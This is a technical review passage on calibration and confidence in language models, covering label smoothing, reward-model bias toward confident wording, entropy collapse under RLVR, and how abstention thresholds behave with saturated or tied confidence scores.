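where $y$ is the token in the data. With four possible tokens and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the target is 0.925 for the right one and 0.025 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a logit gap of $\ln(0.925/0.025)$, or 3.6, whereas without smoothing the gap on a repeated prompt would keep growing.

In a language model, $K$ is the vocabulary size. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the target is 0.9 for the right token and about 0.0000004 for each of the others. These targets correspond to a logit gap of 14.7, and a softmax over four answer letters with gaps of that size would still give the right letter 0.999999. The target therefore limits confidence to about 0.9 only if confidence is computed over the whole vocabulary.

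Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with label smoothing ($\epsilon = 0.1$) and without it. The table shows the ECE on MMLU.

| Training data | Mistral 7B, without → with | Llama 3 8B, without → with | Gemma 2 2B, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
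| Tülu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points. Smoothing also lowered the ECE in every comparison on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. One of these results is probably a copying error, because the HellaSwag results for Mistral and Gemma after fine-tuning on Alpaca are identical to three decimals. Alpaca gave the worst calibration for Mistral and Llama, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

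Smoothing draws the logits together at every token, which explains these improvements better than the limit of 0.9 does. Huang and colleagues prove that the extra term in the loss is, to within a constant, proportional to the average gap between the highest logit and all the others. The limit can't explain why smoothing brought Gemma's mean confidence after Tülu 3 from about 0.87 to within 0.02 of its accuracy of 0.53, far below 0.9. Because smoothing acts much like a higher temperature, the fall in ECE doesn't show that the model got any better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

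The benefit was much smaller for Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters than for the 8-billion-parameter one. Huang and colleagues trace this to the output layer, which computes the logits from a hidden vector of $D$ numbers. The largest gap that this layer can put between one token and all the rest is about $\rho\sqrt{D}$, where $\rho$ combines the scale of the layer's weights with that of the hidden vector. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the highest possible probability is about

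$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{1+(|V|-1)\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}}$$

With a vocabulary of 128,000 and $\rho = 0.2$, a model with $D = 2048$ can't give any token a probability above 0.06, while one with $D = 4096$ can reach 0.74. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become overconfident, so smoothing would have nothing to correct.

But at $\rho = 0.5$ both models can exceed 0.9999, so the result depends on $\rho$. In practice, small models with large vocabularies can be extremely confident, as Qwen3-1.7B is in an experiment described below. Gemma 2 2B is another awkward case, because it has the largest vocabulary in the table and also benefited most. Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit to its logit cap, similar to Gemma 4's, which they believe lets small models become overconfident. But a cap can only narrow the gaps between logits, so by their own formula it should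 make high confidence harder to reach.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

In RLHF the target comes from a reward model, which may itself be biased. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favor high verbalized confidence. They used RewardBench, a test set that pairs a better ("chosen") response to each prompt with a worse ("rejected") one. They made two copies of a response, added a confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other, and recorded which copy the reward model scored higher.

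ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, scored the confident copy higher for 97% of the chosen responses, which is reasonable, but also for 87% of the rejected ones. For another reward model based on Llama 3, the figures were 97% and 94%. When Leng and colleagues gave the chosen response the low confidence number and the rejected response the high one, ArmoRM scored the rejected response higher 59% of the time, up from 8% without any numbers. The bias was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter DPO model, which can also serve as a reward model. It scored the confident copy higher about 60% of the time for both chosen and rejected responses.

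Leng and colleagues propose two corrections to PPO. PPO-M retrains the reward model $R$ on chosen responses $c$ and rejected responses $r$, each with a high number $h$ and a low number $l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\big(R(c,h)-R(c,l)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(R(r,l)-R(r,h)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls when the reward model scores high confidence above low confidence on a chosen response, and low confidence above high confidence on a rejected one. After this retraining, the second Llama 3 reward model gave the higher score to the high-confidence copy for 64% of the chosen responses and 38% of the rejected ones.

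PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence from the response, scores the rest as $\hat r$, and compares that score with a running average $\bar r$ of earlier scores. With the verbalized confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

$$\hat r + 2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 2. A response with a score of 3 gets a reward of 3.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 2.2 at a confidence of 0.1. A response with a score of 1 gets 0.2 and 1.8 at those same confidences.

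Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C rewards an accurate percentage. PPO-M trains the reward model only to prefer high or low numbers. The PPO-C reward is linear in $s$, so a model's expected reward is highest when it states the highest confidence for answers with an above-average expected score and the lowest for the rest, even if its chance of being right is 60%. The scores also measure general quality rather than correctness.

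Leng and colleagues started from SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested each on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. They also ran a control, which used the original reward model but asked for a confidence in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, as PPO-M did. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, without written reasoning:

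| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.718 |
| PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.764 |
| PPO, control | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.775 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.771 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.770 |

PPO-C cut the ECE by more than three quarters but did not improve the AUROC. Its confidence scores are closer to the model's accuracy on average, but no better for choosing which answers to accept. A DPO version of PPO-M improved ranking in some cases. On school mathematics with written reasoning, it raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72, compared with 0.60 for ordinary DPO on the same responses.

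Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO worsened calibration compared with SFT, but for Llama 3 8B the ECE fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Mean confidence can be roughly estimated by adding the accuracy to the ECE, as in the MMLU comparison of base and tuned models. By this estimate, confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. The ECE fell in 9 of them because accuracy rose by more.

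The control gives the best evidence that the reward model's bias matters. In plain PPO, the training prompts didn't ask for a confidence, so there was no stated confidence for the bias to affect. In the control, some prompts did ask for one, and Llama's estimated mean confidence rose to between 0.96 and 1.00 in all 12 cases. In three of those cases, the estimated mean was 1.00 and the AUROC was exactly 0.5, presumably because the model gave every answer a 10. Its confidence in those cases no longer helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The effect on Mistral 7B was much smaller.

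### Entropy collapse in RLVR

RLVR often makes token entropy fall quickly, even though it has no reward model that could score confident wording higher. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The average token entropy fell from about 0.25 to near zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps (1,600 problems, at 32 per step).

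Xu and colleagues estimate whether the update at each token raises or lowers entropy, and find that the reductions outweigh the increases. They rescale the two groups so that they cancel. For example, if the reductions add up to 3 and the increases to 1, they multiply the reductions by 0.5 and the increases by 1.5, so both total 1.5. This kept entropy stable and improved mathematics scores, but they did not measure calibration.

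Jin and colleagues examined confidence using the same model and training problems. They added $\alpha$ times the entropy to the GRPO objective, so a positive $\alpha$ rewards entropy and a negative one penalizes it. They then compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher values. GRPO raised both and narrowed the difference between them. An $\alpha$ of −0.001 narrowed the difference more than plain GRPO did, while 0.001 narrowed it less, and 0.002 less still. Entropy was also higher at higher values of $\alpha$. Because only $\alpha$ differed between these runs, they are better evidence of a causal link than a comparison of released models would be.

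The narrower difference, which Jin and colleagues call miscalibration, concerns ranking rather than calibration, and it does not establish that ranking got worse. If training had only multiplied every average log-probability by 0.1, the difference would have shrunk tenfold, but the AUROC would not have changed. The average also includes every token in the response, many of which have no bearing on whether the answer is right.

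They also tested their derivation that tokens with positive advantages, which come from responses with above-average reward, cause most of the collapse. They did one training run using only tokens with positive or zero advantages, and another using only tokens with negative or zero advantages.

| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 20.4% |
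| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Negative advantages only | 0.88 | 42.7% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus when entropy is low | 0.31 | 45.4% |

The result supports their derivation. The table also shows that a model can gain accuracy while keeping most of its original entropy. The last run did this and was slightly more accurate than ordinary GRPO. Accuracy doesn't measure whether its confidence was also more useful.

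More updates per batch made the collapse worse. The final entropy was 0.118 with one update, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Xu and colleagues saw almost no difference between one update and eight, but they used a learning rate nearly three times as high for the single updates, which probably made up for some of the missing updates. Jin and colleagues also found lower entropy with smaller sets of problems, and generally with less varied ones, although about 600 problems gave much the same accuracy as 17,000.

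### SFT and RLVR on the same models

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al.) compares SFT with RLVR on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models either answered CommonsenseQA questions or judged whether prompts in an OpenAI moderation dataset were safe. For each task, the researchers trained the models on 500 examples and also tested them on a second dataset not used for training. Confidence is the probability of the decision token, which is the answer letter or the word "Safe" or "Unsafe".

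The untrained versions appear to be the released reasoning models, although Yaldiz and colleagues call them base models. The model names lack the "Base" that Qwen adds to its base versions. The table gives accuracy, ECE and their sum, which estimates mean confidence. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| Test and model | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 1.7B | Starting model | 67.5 | 29.9 | 97.4 |
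| | SFT | 68.6 | 7.4 | 75.9 |
| | GRPO | 73.7 | 24.4 | 98.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, 8B | Starting model | 80.5 | 16.8 | 97.3 |
| | SFT | 81.3 | 6.0 | 87.3 |
| | GRPO | 83.8 | 14.8 | 98.6 |
| Moderation, 1.7B | Starting model | 82.2 | 16.2 | 98.4 |
| | SFT | 83.7 | 3.5 | 87.3 |
| | GRPO | 87.8 | 12.2 | 100.0 |

These models were already extremely overconfident before RLVR began, although according to the abstract RLVR "produces extremely overconfident models". GRPO lowered the ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, largely because it raised accuracy, as Yaldiz and colleagues point out. By the rough estimate, mean confidence rose in 11 of the 12. GRPO therefore preserved the overconfidence and usually increased it a little.

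SFT did much better than GRPO on calibration, including on datasets outside the training data. The SFT loss helps explain this, since it was the cross-entropy of the decision token, a proper scoring rule applied to the same probability that the researchers later measured. The SFT models also learned to give the decision immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned in writing first. The confidence after SFT is therefore a probability given the question alone, whereas after GRPO it also depends on a chain of reasoning that has usually reached a conclusion already.

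Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, at a temperature of 1, to investigate the role of the reasoning. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, whether the decision was right or wrong. The researchers argue that RLVR therefore had no well-calibrated responses to reinforce. That is true, but such responses wouldn't have helped much, because the reward for a right answer is 1 whether its token has a probability of 0.7 or 0.999.

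They attribute the high probabilities to the copying described earlier, and infer from further experiments on the decision token that it merely extracts a conclusion from the reasoning and carries no information about confidence. If they are right, the token's probability reflects how clearly the reasoning settled on an answer, so a threshold on it can't catch reasoning that is clear but wrong.

Their remedy is a calibration-aware form of RLVR that adjusts the probability of the decision token directly, instead of relying on the reward to favor well-calibrated responses. It matched RLVR's accuracy and lowered ECE by up to 9 points, and the improvement carried over to data outside the training set. The confidences also covered a wider range.

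Such training can help a system decide when to abstain only if the model can detect something that predicts its errors. Suppose its reasoning is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If the model can distinguish easy questions from hard ones, a proper scoring rule on the decision token is lowest at confidences of 0.95 and 0.6, which also rank the easy answers above the hard ones. Otherwise, the best it can do is give every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy, which would bring the ECE close to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.5.

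### Which stage is to blame

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that instruction tuning harms calibration, while Yaldiz and colleagues found that SFT repaired it and RLVR didn't. In released checkpoints, He and colleagues found that confidence changed differently in two training pipelines. AlpacaFarm trains LLaMA-7B with SFT and then PPO, and confidence on MMLU rose at both stages. Zephyr trains Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO, and confidence stayed the same during SFT but rose sharply with DPO.

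| Starting model | Training | Confidence measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | SFT on Alpaca | Token probability | ECE rose |
| LLaMA-7B after SFT | PPO with LoRA | Token probability | ECE barely changed |
| LLaMA-7B | SFT, then PPO | Answer letter | Confidence rose at both stages |
| Mistral 7B | SFT, then DPO | Answer letter | Confidence rose only with DPO |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | PPO | Verbalized | Confidence rose slightly, ECE mostly fell |
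| Released Qwen3 | SFT on decisions | Decision token, no reasoning | Confidence and ECE fell |
| Released Qwen3 | GRPO | Decision token after reasoning | Confidence stayed near one, ECE fell |

Differences in training strength probably explain why PPO did so little in the second row. LoRA had also protected the model during instruction tuning, and the RLVR runs with more updates per batch lost more entropy. It apparently matters just as much whether the training acts directly on the choice of answer, since He and colleagues also used LoRA for their word-matching task and 500 steps were enough to cause overconfidence.

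The starting model explains most of the disagreement about SFT. A well-calibrated base model can become much more overconfident, while the Qwen3 models already had 97% to 99% confidence and could hardly go higher. Without label smoothing, SFT raised the ECEs of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to between 4 and 13 points on MMLU. It lowered those of the Qwen3 models to between 4 and 12 points on their own tests. This is only a rough pattern, because the tests differ and Gemma 2 2B ended up far outside this range, at 34 points. "SFT" also covers two kinds of training here, imitating long chat responses and predicting the correct label for the task at hand. The second is much more favorable for calibration.

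Neither explanation accounts for the difference between AlpacaFarm and Zephyr during SFT, since both began with base models. The difference may come from the training data. AlpacaFarm's developers generated their instructions by the same method as Alpaca's, and Alpaca gave the worst calibration in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and for two of Huang and colleagues' three models. Zephyr's developers instead used UltraChat, a set of conversations.

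How researchers measured confidence matters most for the comparison of SFT with RLVR. Verbalized confidence can rise because a reward model gives higher scores to responses that state high confidence, and the probability of an answer letter after written reasoning can be near one because the reasoning has already reached that answer. Neither measurement shows how RLVR changed the probability of an answer given only the question. Researchers could find part of the answer without further training by running the test suggested earlier on Yaldiz and colleagues' models from before and after GRPO, sampling many chains of reasoning per question.

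## Tests of abstention by confidence threshold

A system that abstains can work with a badly calibrated model if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones and some threshold can make use of the difference. Most of the training experiments measured calibration error, which can't show whether these conditions hold. Tests of abstention show this directly.

### Whether overconfident scores still rank answers

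*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that they do, covering 15 chat models. The figures below are from the October 2024 version, which covers 14. Twelve are open models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, SOLAR and Yi families, and two are OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

Each model answered 21,407 questions from ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, with two wordings of the prompt. The prompt asked for a letter and no explanation, and the model always output its most likely token. Confidence was the maximum softmax probability (MSP) over the whole vocabulary at the answer letter. The researchers counted a response as wrong, with a confidence of zero, when their program found no answer in it, which happened 0.3% of the time.

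Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models). But the more accurate models were better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, as measured by AUROC (correlation 0.83). The average AUROC ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87% right.

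Among the ten most accurate models, the AUROC was significantly above chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and wording. With thousands of questions per test, though, even a very weak ranking is statistically significant. Mixtral 8x7B's AUROC of 0.537 on WinoGrande was significant but too low to be of much use. WinoGrande had the lowest average AUROC, at 0.579 compared with 0.666 to 0.719 on the other datasets, although the models answered it about as accurately as HellaSwag.

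Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost either 1 or 2. For each model, they used the threshold that scored best on 20 labelled questions. The table shows results with the 2-point penalty. The error rates in the last column are calculated from the published scores and abstention rates.

| Model | AUROC | Abstained | Errors among all answers | Errors among accepted answers |
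|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.573 | 87% | 59% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 52% | 41% | 26% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.599 | 28% | 33% | 29% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.616 | 27% | 31% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.757 | 61% | 33% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.817 | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.855 | 10% | 13% | 9% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, this is a large reduction in errors from a number that requires no extra computation. It fits the theoretical argument that training can stretch the logit gaps without changing their order. At the other extreme, Llama 2 7B gained many points by abstaining on 87% of the questions, but half of its remaining answers were wrong.

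Plaut and colleagues expect ranking to keep improving as models become more accurate. Accuracy isn't the only factor, since SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo both got 67% of the questions right but their AUROCs differed by 0.16. For most of the models, the highest raw logit ranked answers worse than the MSP did, but for SOLAR it ranked them better (0.652 against 0.599). Rounding could explain SOLAR's result by creating ties among MSPs close to one, but the researchers don't report how many values were tied. All 14 models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered without written reasoning, so the trend may not hold for reasoning models.

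### Why a cut-off of 0.9 accepts nearly everything

With a calibrated model, a developer could set the threshold without any labelled questions. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 2 requires a threshold of 0.67. A threshold of 0.9 would limit the chance of error to 10%, which is presumably why round numbers like 0.9 seem sensible.

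Confidence thresholds do almost nothing with a saturated model. In the experiments on Qwen3 reasoning models described earlier, at least 94.6% of responses had a decision token with a probability above 0.99. The smallest model got 32.5% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong. A threshold of 0.9 would reject at most 5.4% of its answers, and even if every rejected answer were wrong, the error rate among the rest would still be about 29%.

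Choosing a stricter round number as the threshold, such as 0.99 or 0.999, is guesswork, because the right value depends on how much training scaled up that model's logits. It is also unsafe to reuse one model's threshold on another. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty measures across the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families and found that larger models tended to have lower uncertainty. A developer who upgrades to a larger model and keeps the old threshold will probably accept more answers, whether or not the extra ones are correct.

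### Fitting the cut-off to labelled questions

A developer can instead fit the threshold to questions with known answers, as Plaut and colleagues did. With a saturated model, the fitted value falls in a very narrow part of the scale. Suppose each question has two options and the logit gaps are spread evenly between 4 and 14 (invented numbers). Every MSP is then above 0.98. To answer half the questions, the system needs an MSP threshold of 0.99988, which corresponds to a logit gap of 9.

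Rounding this threshold to three decimals gives 1.000, which would reject every answer, since even a gap of 14 leaves the MSP slightly below one. A threshold of 0.999 would accept 71% of the answers. If a prompt change lowers every gap by 1, the MSP of an answer at the threshold falls by only 0.0002, but coverage drops from 50% to 40%. A change of 0.0002 at an MSP of 0.8 would hardly matter.

Shifts this large are realistic. The fitted temperatures for the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B reached 5.96 with a plain prompt and 7.24 with its own chat prompt, which suggests that the chat prompt made the gaps about a fifth larger. In the example, that would raise coverage from 50% to 65%. Setting the threshold on the logit gap instead of the probability avoids the rounding problem but doesn't prevent the change in coverage, because the gaps themselves have changed.

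A fitted threshold also has random error. Rabanser and Papernot count this error among the reasons selective systems fall short of the ideal, and note that it shrinks only with the square root of the number of labelled questions. For example, a threshold set at the median of 20 scores should accept half of all new answers, but its true coverage will typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

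Coverage can vary widely when a threshold is fitted on only 20 questions, as the results for Llama 3 70B show. With the 2-point penalty, the model abstained on 42% of the questions under its overall threshold. It abstained on an average of only 20% in the results by dataset, where the researchers evidently fitted a separate threshold for each dataset. The average scores were almost the same, at 46.5 and 46.4 points per 100 questions. Many thresholds scored about equally well, and fitting on small samples produced very different ones. This would be a serious problem for a company with only enough staff to check 20% of the questions.

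Using 20 labelled questions worked nearly as well as using half of the dataset, and every model's average score was at least as high as when it always answered. But scores fell on some individual datasets. With the 1-point penalty, Mistral 7B's score on ARC-Challenge dropped from 41.9 to 35.2. With only 10 questions, even the average sometimes fell. Under the 2-point penalty, Mixtral's average score fell from 7.1 to 4.9 with 10 questions but rose to 15.8 with 20.

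### When many answers share the top score

Fitting a threshold requires different thresholds to choose from. In the tests described earlier, GPT-4o mini returned a probability of exactly one on 45.7% of MMLU questions. At that rate, 457 answers in a set of 1,000 would score exactly 1.0. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 27 of those answers are wrong.

No threshold can separate the 457 tied answers, so a system that accepts any answers must accept all of these, and 27 of them (5.9%) are wrong. Lowering the threshold to accept more answers can't bring the error rate down to 2%, because even if the other 543 answers were all right, the rate would still be 27/1,000, or 2.7%. A system with a 2% error target therefore can't answer any questions, and a cascade with that target would have to send every question to the stronger model.

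Ties also cause a problem for the usual way of describing selective performance. Rabanser and Papernot, for example, define accuracy at each level of coverage using the threshold that produces exactly that coverage. Here, no threshold produces a coverage between zero and 45.7%.

A threshold with a statistical guarantee remains valid in this situation. To get one, the developer first fixes a candidate threshold, then applies it to a fresh set of labelled questions and counts $k$ errors among $n$ accepted answers. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate $\rho$ at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time:

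$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\rho^i(1-\rho)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

If this bound is below the target, the system may use the threshold. With 27 errors in 457 answers, the bound is 8.1%. The developer can therefore promise, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 8.1% while the system answers about 46% of the questions.

The calculation assumes that the labelled questions are a random sample of those the system will face. It assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores, so ties don't invalidate it, though they limit what the developer can guarantee. For a 2% target, no threshold that accepts any answers will pass, so the system can meet the target only by abstaining on every question.

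Rounding the scores could lose a lot of coverage. Suppose a threshold on the unrounded logit gaps accepted 300 of the tied answers, with one error (these figures are also invented). The bound would then be 1.6%, so the system could meet the 2% target while answering 30% of the questions, compared with none using the rounded scores.

Conformal methods use ranks instead of error counts. One version starts with $m$ wrong answers from labelled questions, and accepts a new answer with score $s$ only if

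$$\frac{1 + \#\{\text{wrong answers with score} \ge s\}}{m+1} \le \alpha$$

If the new answer is wrong, it is equally likely to take any place among the $m+1$ wrong answers, so the chance of accepting it is at most $\alpha$. Ties count against acceptance, which can only make the rule more cautious. If 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, 27 of them with a score of 1.0, the left side is 28/201, or 14%, for any answer with the top score. At $\alpha = 10\%$ the system again answers nothing. (This $\alpha$ limits the share of wrong answers that get through. The 5.9% above is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.)

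### Confident errors with an entropy of zero

Semantic entropy, which compares sampled answers, can also produce ties, although it seems like a way around saturated token probabilities. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested three entropy-based scores on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B, using TriviaQA and two medical and biomedical question sets, MedicalQA and BioASQ. The scores were the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, semantic entropy, and the output of a small classifier that predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal activations.

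On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama, 0.844 for Qwen, 0.823 for Ministral and 0.752 for Gemma. These values are respectable, but many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy at or near zero. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples, so it can't distinguish a wrong answer repeated in every sample from a right one.

An invented example shows how a good AUROC can hide this. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and 600 of the right answers and 75 of the wrong ones have zero entropy. If entropy ranks the remaining answers with an AUROC of 0.8, the overall AUROC is about 0.84, much like Qwen's. But the zero-entropy answers have an error rate of 75/675, or 11%. A threshold must accept all of them or none, so a system with a 5% error target couldn't answer any questions.

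Phillips and colleagues found such a floor with Ministral on BioASQ, where entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% without rejecting nearly every question. When they fitted thresholds to strict error targets, the error rates on the test questions stayed well above those targets. Adding a classifier trained to predict correctness lowered the floor, because it could give different scores to answers with the same entropy.

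Confident errors may not fully explain the missed targets. The researchers chose the most permissive threshold whose observed error met the target on the fitting questions, without the safety margin that a Clopper–Pearson bound adds, so a threshold could be too lenient by chance. Their measure of how closely a system meets its targets also treats a system that answers nothing as having the model's full error rate. Some of the apparent excess error at strict targets may therefore come from systems that gave no answers.

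### Questions that should not be answered

An abstaining system should also refuse questions that have no right answer, such as ones with a false premise. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether ordinary confidence helps identify such questions. He gave questions from SelfAware, half of them answerable, to five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each answer, he recorded the average log-probability of its tokens and the entropy at its first token. He then trained a simple classifier on these two numbers, once to predict whether an answer was right and once to predict whether the question was answerable.

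The AUROC of confidence was 0.64 to 0.84 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 for distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, average confidence was 1.03 higher for right answers than for wrong ones on a standardized scale. Average confidence for wrong answers and for answers to unanswerable questions differed by only 0.14, which is small enough to be due to chance.

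Part of the weak result for answerability follows from the models' low accuracy. They got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right, so most of the answerable group consisted of wrong answers, which had about the same confidence as the unanswerable group. If confidence separates right answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.84, and wrong answers from them not at all, a model with 42% accuracy should have an answerability AUROC of

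$$0.42\times0.84 + 0.58\times0.5 = 0.64$$

This is close to the 0.67 that Wagner measured for Llama. Under the same assumptions, a model with 90% accuracy would reach 0.81, so the SelfAware results don't show that confidence would do equally badly in a stronger model.

Wagner's second dataset, CREPE, provides better evidence. It consists of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false assumption. He took 500 questions with a false assumption and 500 ordinary ones. The classifier based on confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58, at or near chance. Since CREPE has no simple answer key, he couldn't check which answers to the ordinary questions were right.

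The likely reason is that when a question assumes something false but sounds familiar, the model may produce a fluent explanation whose probability gives no sign that the question was faulty. By contrast, when Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about invented countries, confidence detected the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, apparently because the unfamiliar names lowered the model's confidence.

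Asking the models directly whether a CREPE question rested on a false premise didn't help much. In Wagner's test, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.67 for four of the models and 0.43 for the fifth. When he told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions instead of answering, it objected to 74% of the questions with false premises, but also to 57% of the sound ones. For example, it claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

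A classifier trained on the models' internal activations did better, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware. However, a classifier trained only on the words of the questions reached 0.87, so much of the difference between the two groups of questions was in their vocabulary. On CREPE, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73 for the activations and 0.59 for the words.

Wagner also measured how much coverage a system loses when its error rates must be guaranteed. Using Clopper–Pearson bounds on SelfAware, he required 90% confidence that the system would both answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and let through at most 50% of the wrong answers. A threshold on the model's confidence alone met these requirements for three of the five models. To keep out the unanswerable questions, those three systems also had to reject most of the models' correct answers, giving only 1 of 8, 3 of 11 and 5 of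 16 of them on the test questions.

Adding a threshold on the activation-based score raised the last of these figures from 5 of 16 to 12 of 16, though with so few answers the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Small samples also made certification difficult. With Qwen2.5-3B, the system accepted one unanswerable question out of 28, and that alone put the bound at 16%, just over the limit. When Wagner repeated the two-threshold procedure on 100 random splits of the data for each of four models, it produced a certificate in 18 to 68 of the splits, depending on the model. The certified systems rarely exceeded the limits on new questions.

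### How ties distort comparisons between scores

Ties can also make a confidence score look better in a published comparison than it would be in use. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé compared five scores for Qwen3-32B on four tasks involving sentiment, product search and question topics. They used the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share of answers the system rejects. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the system rejects everything. A larger area under the curve is better.

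A score with few distinct values gives only a few points on this curve, and researchers must choose how to connect them. Linear interpolation draws straight lines between the points, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next available threshold.

| Confidence score | Area, linear | Area, stepwise | Answers at the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) | 100% |
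| Stated percentage | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) | 92% |
| Stated percentages for the top two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) | 93% |
| Average stated percentage over samples | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) | 45% |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) | 0% |

Agreement among four samples ranked first when the points on the curve were joined by straight lines and last when they were joined by steps. Agreement can take only a handful of values, so there are long gaps between points, and straight lines are misleading across them. For example, accepting all 457 tied answers means rejecting 54.3% of the questions, with an accuracy of 94.1%. The next point on the curve is 100% accuracy at 100% rejection. A straight line between the two implies that the system could reject 77% of the questions and reach an accuracy of about 97%. No threshold does this, and choosing among the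 tied answers at random would leave the accuracy at 94.1%.

In the extreme case, a score that gives every answer the same confidence has a linear area halfway between the model's accuracy and 1. Random confidences had an area of 0.652 in this study, which should be close to the average accuracy, so a constant confidence would have a linear area of about 0.83. That is higher than any of the five real scores, although a constant confidence is useless for deciding what to answer. Merdjanovska and colleagues are right to recommend steps, and older comparisons that favor scores based on a few samples may be misleading.

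Ties also restricted the choice of thresholds. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence took only eight different values, and it was exactly 95% for more than half of the answers. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Getting above 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

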